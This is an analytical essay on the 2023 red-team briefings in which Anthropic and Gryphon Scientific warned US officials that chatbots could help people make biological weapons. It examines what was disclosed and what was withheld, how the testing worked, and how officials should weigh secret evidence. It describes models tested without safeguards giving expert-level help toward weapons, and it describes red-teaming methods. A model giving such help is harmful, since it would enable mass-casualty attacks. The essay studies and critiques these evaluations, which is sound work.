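# Undisclosed red-team findings in policy briefings about AI and biological weapons

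## What officials were told in 2023 and what was withheld

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy working for it, told US officials that these models might soon help people make biological weapons. They published a summary of their findings but withheld the details, which Anthropic called highly sensitive. Officials had to decide how seriously to take a warning that only a small group could check.

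Such briefings have continued. According to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*, the Washington Post reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risk.

Red-teaming means testing a system by having experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. Here the experts were mostly biologists, who asked a chatbot what an attacker might ask. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other tools, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it against a baseline, the result of a comparison group that works without the model. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help.

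The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that true information will spread and cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Under his definition, a fact about a biological weapon is not a hazard if nobody could do harm with it.

### From the first tests to the Senate

Gryphon Scientific began working on language models in February 2023, and Anthropic was the first developer to approach it. Rocco Casagrande, the firm's executive chair and a former United Nations weapons inspector, described the work at the end of that year in his *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). He assigned staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology to the work, and the firm later worked with several developers, large and small.

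Within a few months Casagrande was briefing the White House. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024), by the health-care reporter Riley Griffin and her colleagues, dates the meeting to April 2023 and places it in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. Griffin spoke to several people who attended. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), by Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, names the same building but gives only the year. April 2023 is therefore the most precise date available, and it rests on Bloomberg's account.

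Casagrande brought a prop that he called a stunt, a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024). It held a dozen test tubes of synthetic DNA, which a skilled person might have assembled into something capable of starting a pandemic. Casagrande told the officials that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Those present also heard that the chatbot had given advice on buying the materials and carrying out an attack.

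The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for the instructions, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, which a colleague then took to a White House meeting on biological risks. The article does not name the colleague, but the year, the place and the test tubes all match Casagrande's visit. Bloomberg's journalists, however, present the box as the outcome of Gryphon's tests of Claude. If both accounts describe the same box, they disagree about which company's chatbot wrote the recipe.

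The disagreement affects what the box was evidence of. Anthropic's testers used Claude through a special interface that lacked the monitoring on its public service. A recipe from ChatGPT would be evidence about another company's product, possibly in the form available to any customer.

On either account, the box showed only that the pieces were obtainable and that a chatbot had named them. Nobody assembled them. If the New York Times is right, a professional genetic engineer asked the questions and judged the answers, so the exercise could not show what a beginner would have managed. None of the accounts mentions anyone trying the same task with a search engine, which is the comparison needed to measure uplift.

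The public part of the warning came in one week of July. On 21 July, President Biden spoke about AI at the White House with technology executives present (Smith, 2023, *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*). That day seven AI companies, among them Anthropic, announced voluntary commitments, one of which was to test their systems, internally and with outsiders, for risks such as biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on AI four days later, welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

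Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified at that hearing on 25 July. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) he explained that certain steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that Anthropic had studied whether AI systems could supply it. They could supply some of it, he wrote, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated that in two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place, there would be a substantial risk of systems that could fill in every missing piece, giving many more people the technical means for a large-scale attack.

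Amodei told the senators that he was giving the findings at a very coarse level of detail, and offered a fuller private briefing to any who wanted one. He added that Anthropic had already briefed people in government and in private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". This was his own account of their reaction, and he named none of them. His statement still had an effect, and Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) records worry among both Democrats and Republicans.

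The next day Anthropic published a blog post, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which remains its fullest public account of the 2023 work. The company's staff had spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, and had found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level. This happened infrequently in most of the areas they studied but often in others. They expected that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person's work relative to internet access alone, and could let that person do things otherwise out of reach. They described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

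The post and the testimony give the same forecast of two to three years but differ in emphasis. Amodei's written testimony includes the words "incompletely and unreliably" and mentions the first signs of risk, but it never describes the effect at the time as small. A senator who read only the testimony would have seen the phrase "extraordinarily grave threats" on the first page but found no estimate of how large the effect was in July 2023.

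### The executive order and what led to it

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The consultancy DGA Group described biosecurity as one of the order's central concerns and noted that the order required developers of advanced models to give the government their red-team results. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris warned in a speech that "AI-formulated bioweapons" could endanger millions of lives.

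The evidence does not establish that the briefing with the box of test tubes led to the order. Bloomberg's presenter says the order came a few months after the briefing but does not claim that one caused the other. Griffin goes further, saying her reporting suggested to her that the early briefings were the starting point of a large government effort to rethink biological risk. Her judgement is plausible, but it concerns official attention and does not show who put which clause into the order.

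About a month before the briefing, on 8 March 2023, Jason Matheny, chief executive of the US research organisation RAND, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony, as Amodei pointed out in his own. RAND also advised on the order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a hostile letter to Matheny, dated 13 September 2024, that attributes to RAND "an outsized role" in the drafting. It also cites a RAND spokesperson's milder account, that the organisation had made initial recommendations for some provisions. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* relays a Politico report that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements.

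The letter's author wanted to discredit the order and had reason to exaggerate RAND's part in it. But even by the spokesperson's account, officials were hearing about AI and biological weapons through more than one channel. The channels also overlapped, since RAND's researchers were working with Gryphon on an experiment that same year. President Trump revoked the order soon after he returned to office in 2025.

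In November, Anthropic declined to comment further on the findings for the journalist Louise Matsakis's article *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Casagrande told her the models were a lot more capable at science than he had expected. On 6 December he gave his written statement to a Senate forum on AI risk convened by Senator Chuck Schumer. He described it as a high-level summary of what he could share publicly, and left out the White House briefing and the box.

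### How Gryphon tested the models

Casagrande's statement gives more detail about method than anything Anthropic had published. His team first wrote a rubric of several dozen fixed questions about what he called critical knowledge gaps, the points where someone trying to make a biological weapon would get stuck for lack of knowledge. The questions covered the whole process, from choosing an agent to using it.

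The team put every question to the models at least ten times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question correctly once and invent an answer the next time. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but that they answered almost all the questions accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones accurately nearly every time. One member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research on a virus capable of causing a pandemic, judged that the models could solve common laboratory problems with that virus as well as a postdoctoral researcher could.

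Casagrande's "at least sometimes" is weaker than it sounds. If a model gets a question right once in ten tries on average, the chance that it gets it right at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. At one in five the chance is about 89 per cent, so a model that was wrong four times out of five on every question would probably still answer almost all of them "at least sometimes". "Nearly always" is also somewhat loose, since a model that is right three times in four will answer correctly ten times in a row in about one in eighteen series of ten.

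A second calculation shows how much the threat depends on the rate of accurate answers. Anthropic wrote that causing harm usually means combining many accurate pieces of information, and Casagrande's list of topics falls into seven stages. If a user gets one answer per stage, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, all seven will be right a little under half the time. If each has a 50 per cent chance, all seven will be right less than once in a hundred times. Real use would be less simple, since a trained scientist would spot some of the errors and ask again, while a beginner might not notice them at all. But the first result would be an emergency and the second a warning sign, and the published descriptions are consistent with either.

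This also explains how Amodei and Casagrande could describe the same work so differently. In July, Amodei told senators that the systems filled in some steps, incompletely and unreliably. In December, Casagrande wrote that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information across every step. Both can be true if the models occasionally gave good answers on most steps, but neither man said how often they did.

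Gryphon's other main test looked at whether the models were improving. With the developers' help, the team tested versions that simulated how the models would have performed several months or a year earlier. Casagrande described more than a dozen questions "asked 10,000 times", and the older versions did significantly worse. He did not make clear whether 10,000 was the number of tries per question or the total, which would mean fewer than a thousand tries per question. Either number is ample for detecting a difference, so the finding that newer models did better is probably the best-supported one in the statement.

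The implications of that trend for the future are much less certain. Casagrande inferred that the next generation of models would make fewer mistakes, and wrote that a study done a year later, in 2024, might already find models that could truly aid misuse. Anthropic's forecast of two to three years, counted from July 2023, pointed to the period from mid-2025 to mid-2026. Both forecasts assumed that developers would add no further safeguards, and neither included the scores a reader would need to see how steep the trend was.

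Casagrande wrote that the red-teaming could not by itself show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a chatbot was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He called the lack of any sufficiently large comparison a major shortcoming of the work so far, and could cite only a small, preliminary planning experiment that RAND had run with his team.

Anthropic's post is less consistent on this point. Its staff wrote that a model without safeguards could speed up a malicious person compared with internet access alone, which is a claim about uplift. A few paragraphs later, they listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments they still wanted to run. The claim that the effect existed and was small therefore rested on the judgement of experts who had talked to the model at length. Their knowledge of the subject makes it harder for them to judge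 how far a beginner would get with a search engine.

### What the public record contains and what it lacks

The table below lists the main disclosures alongside the corresponding gaps. The last column classifies each gap by its possible reason.

| Subject | What the public record discloses | What is missing | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | More than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts over six months (Anthropic) | Exact model versions | Plain fact about method |
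| Questions | A rubric of several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon (Casagrande) | The questions and their correct answers | Dangerous content |
| Reliability | Testers asked each question at least ten times; the models got almost all right at least sometimes (Casagrande) | Success rates | Overall rates are plain facts about method; rates for single questions come close to dangerous content |
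| Grading | Staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology did the work (Casagrande) | Grading rules and agreement among graders | Plain fact about method, apart from the answer key |
| Older models | Testers asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times; simulated older models did significantly worse (Casagrande) | The scores, and how developers simulated the older models | The scores are plain facts about method; the simulation is commercially sensitive |
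| Size of the effect | "Likely small today" (Anthropic) | A comparison with a search engine | Plain fact about method |
| Timing | A risk within two to three years without safeguards (Anthropic, Amodei) | The calculation behind the forecast | Plain fact about method |

Anthropic wrote that its staff and the experts started by defining which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be before they counted as a danger. The post also omits this standard, so readers cannot tell how far below it the 2023 models fell.

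There is no public record of what the White House saw beyond the public summary. Griffin's sources described the box, the recipe and the advice on materials and targets, but did not say whether Casagrande showed the officials the rubric, the scores or the transcripts. Anthropic wrote in July that it was briefing governments and other laboratories "on the details of what we have found", so some people in government probably received more than the public did. It is not known which details they received, or whether these included the numbers missing from the table.

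### Where the hazard argument holds

There is a strong argument for keeping the questions and answers secret. Gryphon built its rubric from the points where attackers tend to fail. Even without the answers, a hostile reader could learn from it which problems to solve and in what order, as sorted by specialists with decades of experience. Publishing the correct answers would be worse, because together they would come close to the instructions that the exercise was meant to keep from spreading. Much of this information may already exist in scattered publications, but gathering and checking it is a large part of the work, and publishing the rubric would spare everyone that work.

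Publishing the questions also cannot be undone, and honest readers lose little by not seeing them. A senator does not need to read a virology question to understand a score. Developers would no longer be able to rely on the test, because later models could learn the published answers from the web and pass or fail for the wrong reason.

Gryphon's later work gives a reason to be careful even about partial publication. Casagrande held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to list the kinds of misuse that developers should prevent, and one was a model helping someone reconstruct passages removed from sensitive scientific documents. If models can do that, publishing the rubric with its most dangerous lines blacked out would protect less than it seems to, and a cautious author would remove more of the surrounding text.

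Commercially sensitive material is a different case. The developers helped to simulate older versions of their models, which may have involved unreleased versions or details of their training methods. The exact workings of Anthropic's filters are also commercially sensitive, and describing them could help people defeat them. Results broken down by company are sensitive too, because Gryphon worked for several competing developers, and Casagrande wrote of "the models" without attributing a finding to any one of them. A company can have good reasons to keep all this private, but they are mostly business reasons. An official who is told that something is too dangerous to release is entitled to ask whether releasing it would endanger the public or be awkward for the company.

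The argument is weakest for plain facts about method. Bostrom's definition requires that the information cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It is hard to see how an attacker would be helped by learning how many specialists marked each answer, whether they counted half-right answers as right, or the date of the model version tested.

Small facts can add up in ways that the person deciding what to publish may not foresee. In 2023, that was some reason to withhold success rates on single questions, which would have shown a hostile reader where to trust the chatbot and where to distrust it, but it was a very weak reason to withhold an average over the entire rubric. Casagrande had already said which kinds of help he thought most valuable to trained scientists and which to people with less training, and Anthropic had already said publicly that its models sometimes performed at an expert's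 level. If those general statements were safe to publish, adding an average would have made them much more informative with little added danger.

The other reply is practical. The work was new, and Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI systems was in its infancy. Scientists don't usually report their methods in a blog post or a short statement to a forum. Sorting harmless details from harmful ones takes time, a mistake cannot be undone, and releasing only a summary is easy and safe for the company. These reasons probably explain a good part of what happened, but convenience and caution are a weaker justification than a claim that the missing facts were dangerous.

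Some of the missing facts may not have existed. Anthropic had not yet run the comparison with a search engine in July, so it had no result to withhold. Testers may not have measured agreement among graders either. To measure it, two specialists mark the same answers independently, and the testers check how much more often the two agree than they would by chance. A report that the experts mostly agreed would mean little without this correction, because two graders who each passed 80 per cent of answers at random would still agree 68 per cent of the time.

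Neither Anthropic nor Casagrande wrote whether anyone had measured how often the graders agreed, so an outsider in 2023 could not tell whether Gryphon had found high agreement, found low agreement, or not measured it. If the graders often disagreed, "accurate" in the 2023 statements meant accurate in the opinion of whoever was grading.

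## How an official can weigh a claim without seeing the evidence

Casagrande's phrase "accurately at least sometimes" gave an official in 2023 very little idea of how reliable the models were. Even a model that is right only one time in ten will probably answer a given question correctly at least once in ten tries, so without a success rate the official could not tell a nearly useless model from a dependable one.

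An attacker would need much more than one good answer. If a model advises correctly 80 per cent of the time on each of the seven steps in Casagrande's list of topics, its chance of getting them all right is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. Someone who depended on it at every step would usually fail, even though most people would call a model with 80 per cent accuracy reliable.

That calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that getting one right doesn't change the chance of getting the next right. Real errors probably cluster. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all seven steps right or all seven wrong, the chance of getting all seven right is 80 per cent. Errors can also be concentrated in one subject. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time on six steps and 20 per cent of the time on the seventh, its average is still 80 per cent, but its chance of getting all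 seven right falls to about 11 per cent. Anthropic reported that expert-level answers were infrequent in most areas and frequent in others, so some unevenness is likely, and even an honestly reported average would leave out a lot.

A chatbot's usefulness also depends heavily on whether the user can recognise a right answer. With the poor model, which is right one time in ten, a person who accepts its first answer at each of the seven steps will get a full set of right answers about once in ten million attempts. A person who asks each question ten times, and can pick out the right answer whenever it appears, will get a full set about 5 per cent of the time. With a model that is right half the time, the first person will succeed under 1 per cent of the time and the second over 99 per cent. The same chatbot can therefore be nearly useless to beginners and very useful to trained scientists like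 Gryphon's testers, who need it less.

Casagrande had some evidence that errors mattered in practice. In the small, preliminary experiment that RAND ran with Gryphon, teams with similar training planned an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model produced significantly better operational plans, but their scientific plans were not significantly different. Casagrande suggested that the models may have made too many mistakes to support a scientific programme with many steps, or that researchers new to chatbots had used them badly.

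### What a demonstration proves

The box of test tubes at the White House was vivid, and the officials in the room had to decide how much it should change their minds. Bayes' rule is a way to work this out. A person starts with a degree of belief in a claim, called the prior. When she sees new evidence, she estimates how probable it would be if the claim were true and how probable if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. She multiplies her prior odds by this ratio to get her updated odds.

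In an example with invented numbers, an official starts out 10 per cent sure that a chatbot gives a would-be attacker substantial uplift, which is odds of 1 to 9. She thinks a successful demonstration would appear with probability 0.9 if the uplift is real and 0.6 if it is not. The second probability is high because a biologist who knows what to ask could probably get a list of materials from a chatbot anyway, and perhaps from a library. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a successful demonstration raises her odds to 1.5 to 9 and her belief to about 14 per cent.

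Now suppose she learns instead of a controlled comparison in which beginners with the chatbot clearly did better than beginners with a search engine. She gives this result a probability of 0.8 if the uplift is real and 0.1 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 8, so her belief that the uplift is real rises from 10 per cent to about 47 per cent. The table below adds two variations and a second official who starts undecided. All its probabilities are invented.

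| Evidence | Probability if uplift is real | Probability if it is not | Belief, starting from 10% | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration that worked | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% | 60% |
| A demonstration that worked at least once in five attempts | almost 1 | 0.99 | 10% | 50% |
| A large controlled comparison that found an advantage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 89% |
| A small controlled comparison that found an advantage | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18% | 67% |

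In the second row, the presenter can make five independent attempts. At least one success is then almost certain whether or not the uplift is real, so the official learns almost nothing from seeing one. The last row covers experiments with few participants, which often miss a real effect. A positive result from such an experiment is only slightly better evidence than a good demonstration.

A controlled comparison is also worth more because it can produce a result that the person running it did not want. If the large comparison found no advantage, the first official's belief would fall from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. A failed demonstration would lower it by a similar amount, but nobody presents failed demonstrations to the White House.

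Theatre and secrecy can both make evidence seem stronger than it is. Austin Carson, a political scientist interviewed for the University of Chicago's *When governments share their secrets and when they don't*, recalled Colin Powell's presentation of secret intelligence as theatre, with a script and a dozen staff. The psychology paper *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on how people judge secret information in US foreign policy. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, they rated government documents as higher quality when the documents were secret. The experiments did not test scientific briefings, but an official who is told that the details are too dangerous to share has good reason to check whether she is giving the claim extra weight because it is secret.

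### Judging the speaker

An official who cannot examine the evidence has to judge the people presenting it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He separated esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which outsiders can check too. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the two experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their past record.

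Goldman's novice can watch two experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never can, the novice has a sign of who knows more, even without following the content. Officials in 2023 were in a worse position, because no rival expert at the White House or in the Senate had seen the results and could object to them.

Credentials were the easiest thing to check. Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) ranks expertise from laypeople up to the leaders of a field, and gives much more weight to people who regularly publish research in it. Gryphon's staff had strong credentials in virology and biosecurity, but the warning covered several subjects. Although a virologist can judge whether an answer about a virus is right, finding out whether a beginner would succeed with that answer takes an experiment with beginners.

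The forecast was about yet another subject, the pace of AI progress. Amodei told the senators that he was one of the researchers who first documented the smooth, rapid improvement of AI systems, in 2018, so he had standing to speak about the general trend. He said the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was roughly doubling every year. Together, these give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. The forecast depended on how much of this growth it would take to make unreliable answers about biology reliable, which Amodei did not explain.

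Goldman also showed that a second person's agreement adds support for a claim only if it is at least partly independent, meaning that the second person would be more likely to agree with the first if the claim were true than if it were false. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's own word. Amodei said that everyone Anthropic had briefed found the results disquieting, but a person can be disquieted by a result without having checked it. If the people briefed all heard the same summary and would have been alarmed by it whether or not it was true, their number adds no support.

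Goldman allows that a second person does add evidence if she hears the first expert's reasons, looks hard for faults and finds none. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government virologist reads the transcripts and would endorse a sound case nine times in ten and an unsound one three times in ten. Her endorsement would raise the official's 14 per cent to 33 per cent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Even a supporter whose view depends on the first expert's might add something, for instance if she has a history of backing research teams that turned out to be right. An official would have to know who the supporters were to use this, and Amodei did not name them.

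An official can usually find out easily who paid for the work. Anthropic, for example, hired Gryphon. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that officials should always give some weight to a sponsor's interest.

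Anthropic had reasons both to raise the alarm and to avoid raising it. It had launched Claude 2 to the US public in the same month as the hearing, so telling senators that its technology might help with weapons was a commercial risk. But the alarm could also help the company. Amodei asked Congress to require that new models pass safety tests before release, and Anthropic had already begun such testing while many rivals had not. He also warned that bad actors could repurpose open-source models, which competed with Anthropic's product. He conceded, however, that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, which would have affected Anthropic too. Gryphon's interests were also mixed. A consultancy that tests for danger gets more work when it finds some, but Gryphon's clients were the companies whose models it was testing.

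*Living with Ignorance*, a philosophical chapter on trusting experts who may have strategic reasons for what they say, asks whether a novice's situation is hopeless when every expert may be biased. An official's situation is difficult but not hopeless, because she can judge each of the speaker's statements separately. The forecast of substantial risk within two to three years helped a company that wanted new rules, so she should give it less weight if she has only that company's word for it. The statement that the effect was "likely small today" did not help the company's case for urgency, so it deserves more weight.

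Lawyers call a statement that hurts the speaker's own case an admission against interest. Casagrande acknowledged that a large comparison was missing and that the result on the science was weak. He also wrote that a study a year earlier would probably have found the risk to be low. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Red teaming and model evaluations* how hard it was to build robust and reliable tests of its models. A speaker may admit small things in order to be believed about large ones, so an official should look for admissions that weaken the main claim. Casagrande's remark about the missing comparison did, because without that comparison the size of the effect was unmeasured.

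Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. Few people can calculate a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right city on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. The 2023 warnings contained dated forecasts, so in principle time would test them. But Amodei forecast a substantial risk if developers added no appropriate safeguards, which makes the test harder. If no attack happened, he could credit the safeguards, so the fair way to check his forecast would be to test models with their safeguards off.

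Warnings based on secret evidence have a mixed record. The blog post *Should we Defer to Secret Evidence?* quotes the legal writer Stuart Benjamin, who gives examples on both sides. President Johnson knew more about the Gulf of Tonkin incident than his doubters did, but the doubters were right. Many people believed that Julius Rosenberg was innocent. The government had evidence that they lacked, and it was right. An official therefore can't judge a claim true or false just because the evidence is secret or the speaker has better access to the facts.

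Levy (2024) raises a serious objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, arguing that novices need expertise to apply Goldman's criteria at all. To know whether two scientists agree independently, a novice has to know how much scientists in that field normally rely on one another. Both sides in a lasting dispute usually have excellent credentials, each can accuse the other of having interests at stake, and a skilled debater can outperform a real expert. Levy thinks people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones.

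Levy is probably right about an ordinary citizen trying to settle a scientific controversy alone, but officials can call the speaker back, demand written answers and give them to a scientist in their own agency. That is a sensible way to extend trust as Levy describes. His objection is strongest when it comes to judging a speaker's interests. In 2023, officials and everyone else outside Anthropic could only guess whether its fear of losing customers outweighed its wish for rules.

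### Questions that need no dangerous answer

The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for legislators, advises people who cannot judge a claim themselves to use everyday social judgement to decide whom to believe, and suggests questions to help them. An official who hears a warning about AI and biological weapons can ask more specific questions. The ones below would have drawn out most of the information missing in 2023, and a speaker could answer all of them without describing a pathogen, a method or a test question.

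- How many times did you ask each question, and what share of all the answers was right?
- How well did similar people do without the model? If nobody has made the comparison, the speaker can say so.
- Who put the questions to the model, and would that person have noticed a wrong answer?
- Who graded the answers, how often did two graders agree, and did they know which answers came from a model?
- Was this the version that customers use, with its safeguards on, or a special version without them?
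- How many demonstrations did you attempt before the one you are showing me?
- What result would have lowered your concern, and did you write that down before you started?
- Who has seen the full results, and did any of them try to prove you wrong?
- Who paid for the work, and could the client have stopped you from reporting something else?
- What should we expect to see by a particular date if you are right, and what would show that you were wrong?

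The question about lowering concern is the most revealing, because a test that could only have produced alarm provides little information. Casagrande had a partial answer, since his comparison with older versions showed that the questions could at least distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one. Whether they could also distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one depended on how accurate the answers had to be to justify concern.

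"We have not measured that" is a good reply, and in 2023 it would have been the honest one if an official had asked how similar people did without the model. Saying that the average success rate is itself too dangerous to share is a much worse answer. Anderson counts it against experts if they refuse to share data "for no good reason", or take their ideas to politicians and the press before making their case to other specialists. Danger is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but not plain facts about method.

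### Acting on weak evidence

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree. An official may not have that option, because waiting is also a choice. Amodei urged senators to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years. The general argument is precautionary. If the harm would be extreme and perhaps irreversible, officials may act on evidence too weak to settle a scientific question.

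Lacey argues in *How Trustworthy and Authoritative Is Scientific Input into Public Policy Deliberations?* that ethical and social values affect how well the data must support a claim about risk before it decides policy. If so, an official should not let the company giving the warning set that standard. The company can report how strong its evidence is, but how much evidence is enough depends on what the public would lose if officials acted on a false warning or ignored a true one.

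Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the official is 14 per cent sure the uplift is real, as she was after the demonstration. If it is real, it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $140 million a year. A measure that removes half the added risk is worth up to $70 million a year, so she should adopt one that costs $20 million and reject one that costs $5 billion. If a controlled comparison raises her confidence to 47 per cent, the measure is worth up to $235 million a year, and both decisions stay the same.

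The argument becomes unreliable when the assumed harm is very large. If the disaster would cost a hundred times as much, the measure is worth $7 billion a year at 14 per cent, and the expensive option is justified. The official's guess about the size of the harm then affects the result far more than anything she learned about chatbots. If she imagines a large enough disaster, any warning would justify any measure, however poor the evidence. Amodei told the same senators that AI could greatly speed up treatments for diseases such as cancer, so a long delay might also lead to deaths.

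The guess of one in a thousand also has little evidence behind it. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer, for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to know whether lack of knowledge is what stops people. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and hardly any of the people who earn them have attacked anyone.

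It therefore makes sense to sort the possible measures by how much would be lost if the warning turned out to be wrong, and by how easily a government could undo them. Paying for the missing comparison does well on both counts because it costs little and commits nobody to anything, and either result would be useful. Amodei himself asked Congress to fund research on measurement and suggested that NIST, the US standards agency, oversee model testing.

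Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another cheap measure. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against databases of dangerous sequences and ask suspicious customers what they are doing. Screening would be worth having even if chatbots gave attackers no help, because an attacker who learned everything from textbooks would still need materials. Biden's order of October 2023 would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen, but Trump rescinded it, and no US rule required screening when Transformer published its article in early 2026. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told the magazine that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI.

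Limits on openly released models are much harder to justify on weak evidence. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of these models, which are the numbers that make them work. Anthropic warned in 2023 that bad actors might extract dangerous abilities from models adapted from such weights. The case for precaution is strongest here, because a government can lift a restriction later but a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

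Restricting open models does damage that a later repeal would not fully undo. Small developers may give up, and outside researchers lose models they can examine freely, including to check claims like Anthropic's. The restriction would also burden the claimant's competitors, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence than the claimant's word. Amodei told the senators that if the United States gave up the technology, its power would pass to adversaries. If that is a good reason for Anthropic to keep building, it also weakens the case for a purely American limit on open models, since a developer abroad could still release one.

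A delay before release is easier to defend than a ban. A government could ask the developer of an unusually capable open model to wait while independent testers compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have a search engine. The delay would end on a fixed date unless the testers found that the model gave a clear advantage. This would be a much smaller burden than a permanent restriction, and it would not apply to weaker models. Anthropic's July 2023 warning about open models was conditional on the release of "sufficiently capable" ones, and the company thought the effect of its own models was still likely to be small. On that evidence, there was a reasonable case for testing stronger open models before release, but a poor one for restricting those already in circulation.

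## How secrecy limited outside criticism

Officials in 2023 could at least question the people who briefed them, but outside scientists could neither do that nor repeat the experiment. To repeat it, they would have needed Gryphon's questions, a way to mark the answers as its biologists had, and the same model in the same condition.

Gryphon kept the questions secret. A qualified outsider could have written her own, but if the model had then seemed much weaker than Gryphon described, nobody could have told whether Gryphon had overrated it or her questions were harder. Gryphon also published no overall score, so she would have had nothing to compare hers with.

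An outside critic would also have had trouble assessing how the answers were marked. A biologist marking them has to decide, for example, whether to pass an answer that describes a procedure correctly but gets one quantity wrong. Gryphon did not publish its rule for such cases, and Anthropic did not publish its standard for when answers become dangerous, so two teams could have read the same transcripts and reached opposite conclusions.

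Outsiders also could not test the same model. Gryphon's testers used a private interface without the usual monitoring, and by late July 2023 Anthropic had changed its training process and added filters to the public version of Claude. An outsider who asked the public version the right questions and was refused would have learned something about the safeguards but very little about the underlying model. Outsiders also could not have repeated the comparison with older models without the developers' help.

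According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company had given some safety researchers special access to Claude since 2022, before the model was on sale. But Anthropic chose the researchers, and access to Claude would not have given them the questions or the marking rules. In its July post, Anthropic also invited other laboratories and evaluation groups to get in touch, and called for impartial third parties to run such tests in future.

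### Checking the citations

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised developers not to release a model openly if the threats outweighed the benefits. One of its examples was a model that could materially assist the development of biological weapons. In November 2023 an anonymous blogger who writes as 1a3orn criticized the paper without needing access to undisclosed findings, by following every citation in it about biological risk for a piece called *Propaganda or Science*.

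The blogger 1a3orn looked for evidence that language models give people information they could not easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that lack of this information is what stops people from making weapons. For the second point, 1a3orn drew a comparison with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve little.

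The table shows what the blogger found.

| Citation | Claim it supported in the policy paper | What 1a3orn found |
|---|---|---|
| Two papers on chemistry systems built around GPT-4 | AI can aid and automate research | Human experts had built their knowledge into the prompts and tools, including 17 special tools in one case |
| A chairperson's statement after a biosecurity meeting | There are "pressing concerns" about extreme biological risk | Mostly references to government documents and testimony, with no independent evidence about language models |
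| OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 | GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds | The compounds were already publicly available online |
| Anthropic's July post and a newspaper report of Amodei's testimony | Tests of Claude 2 had found significant potential for biosecurity risk | Conclusions without the data behind them |
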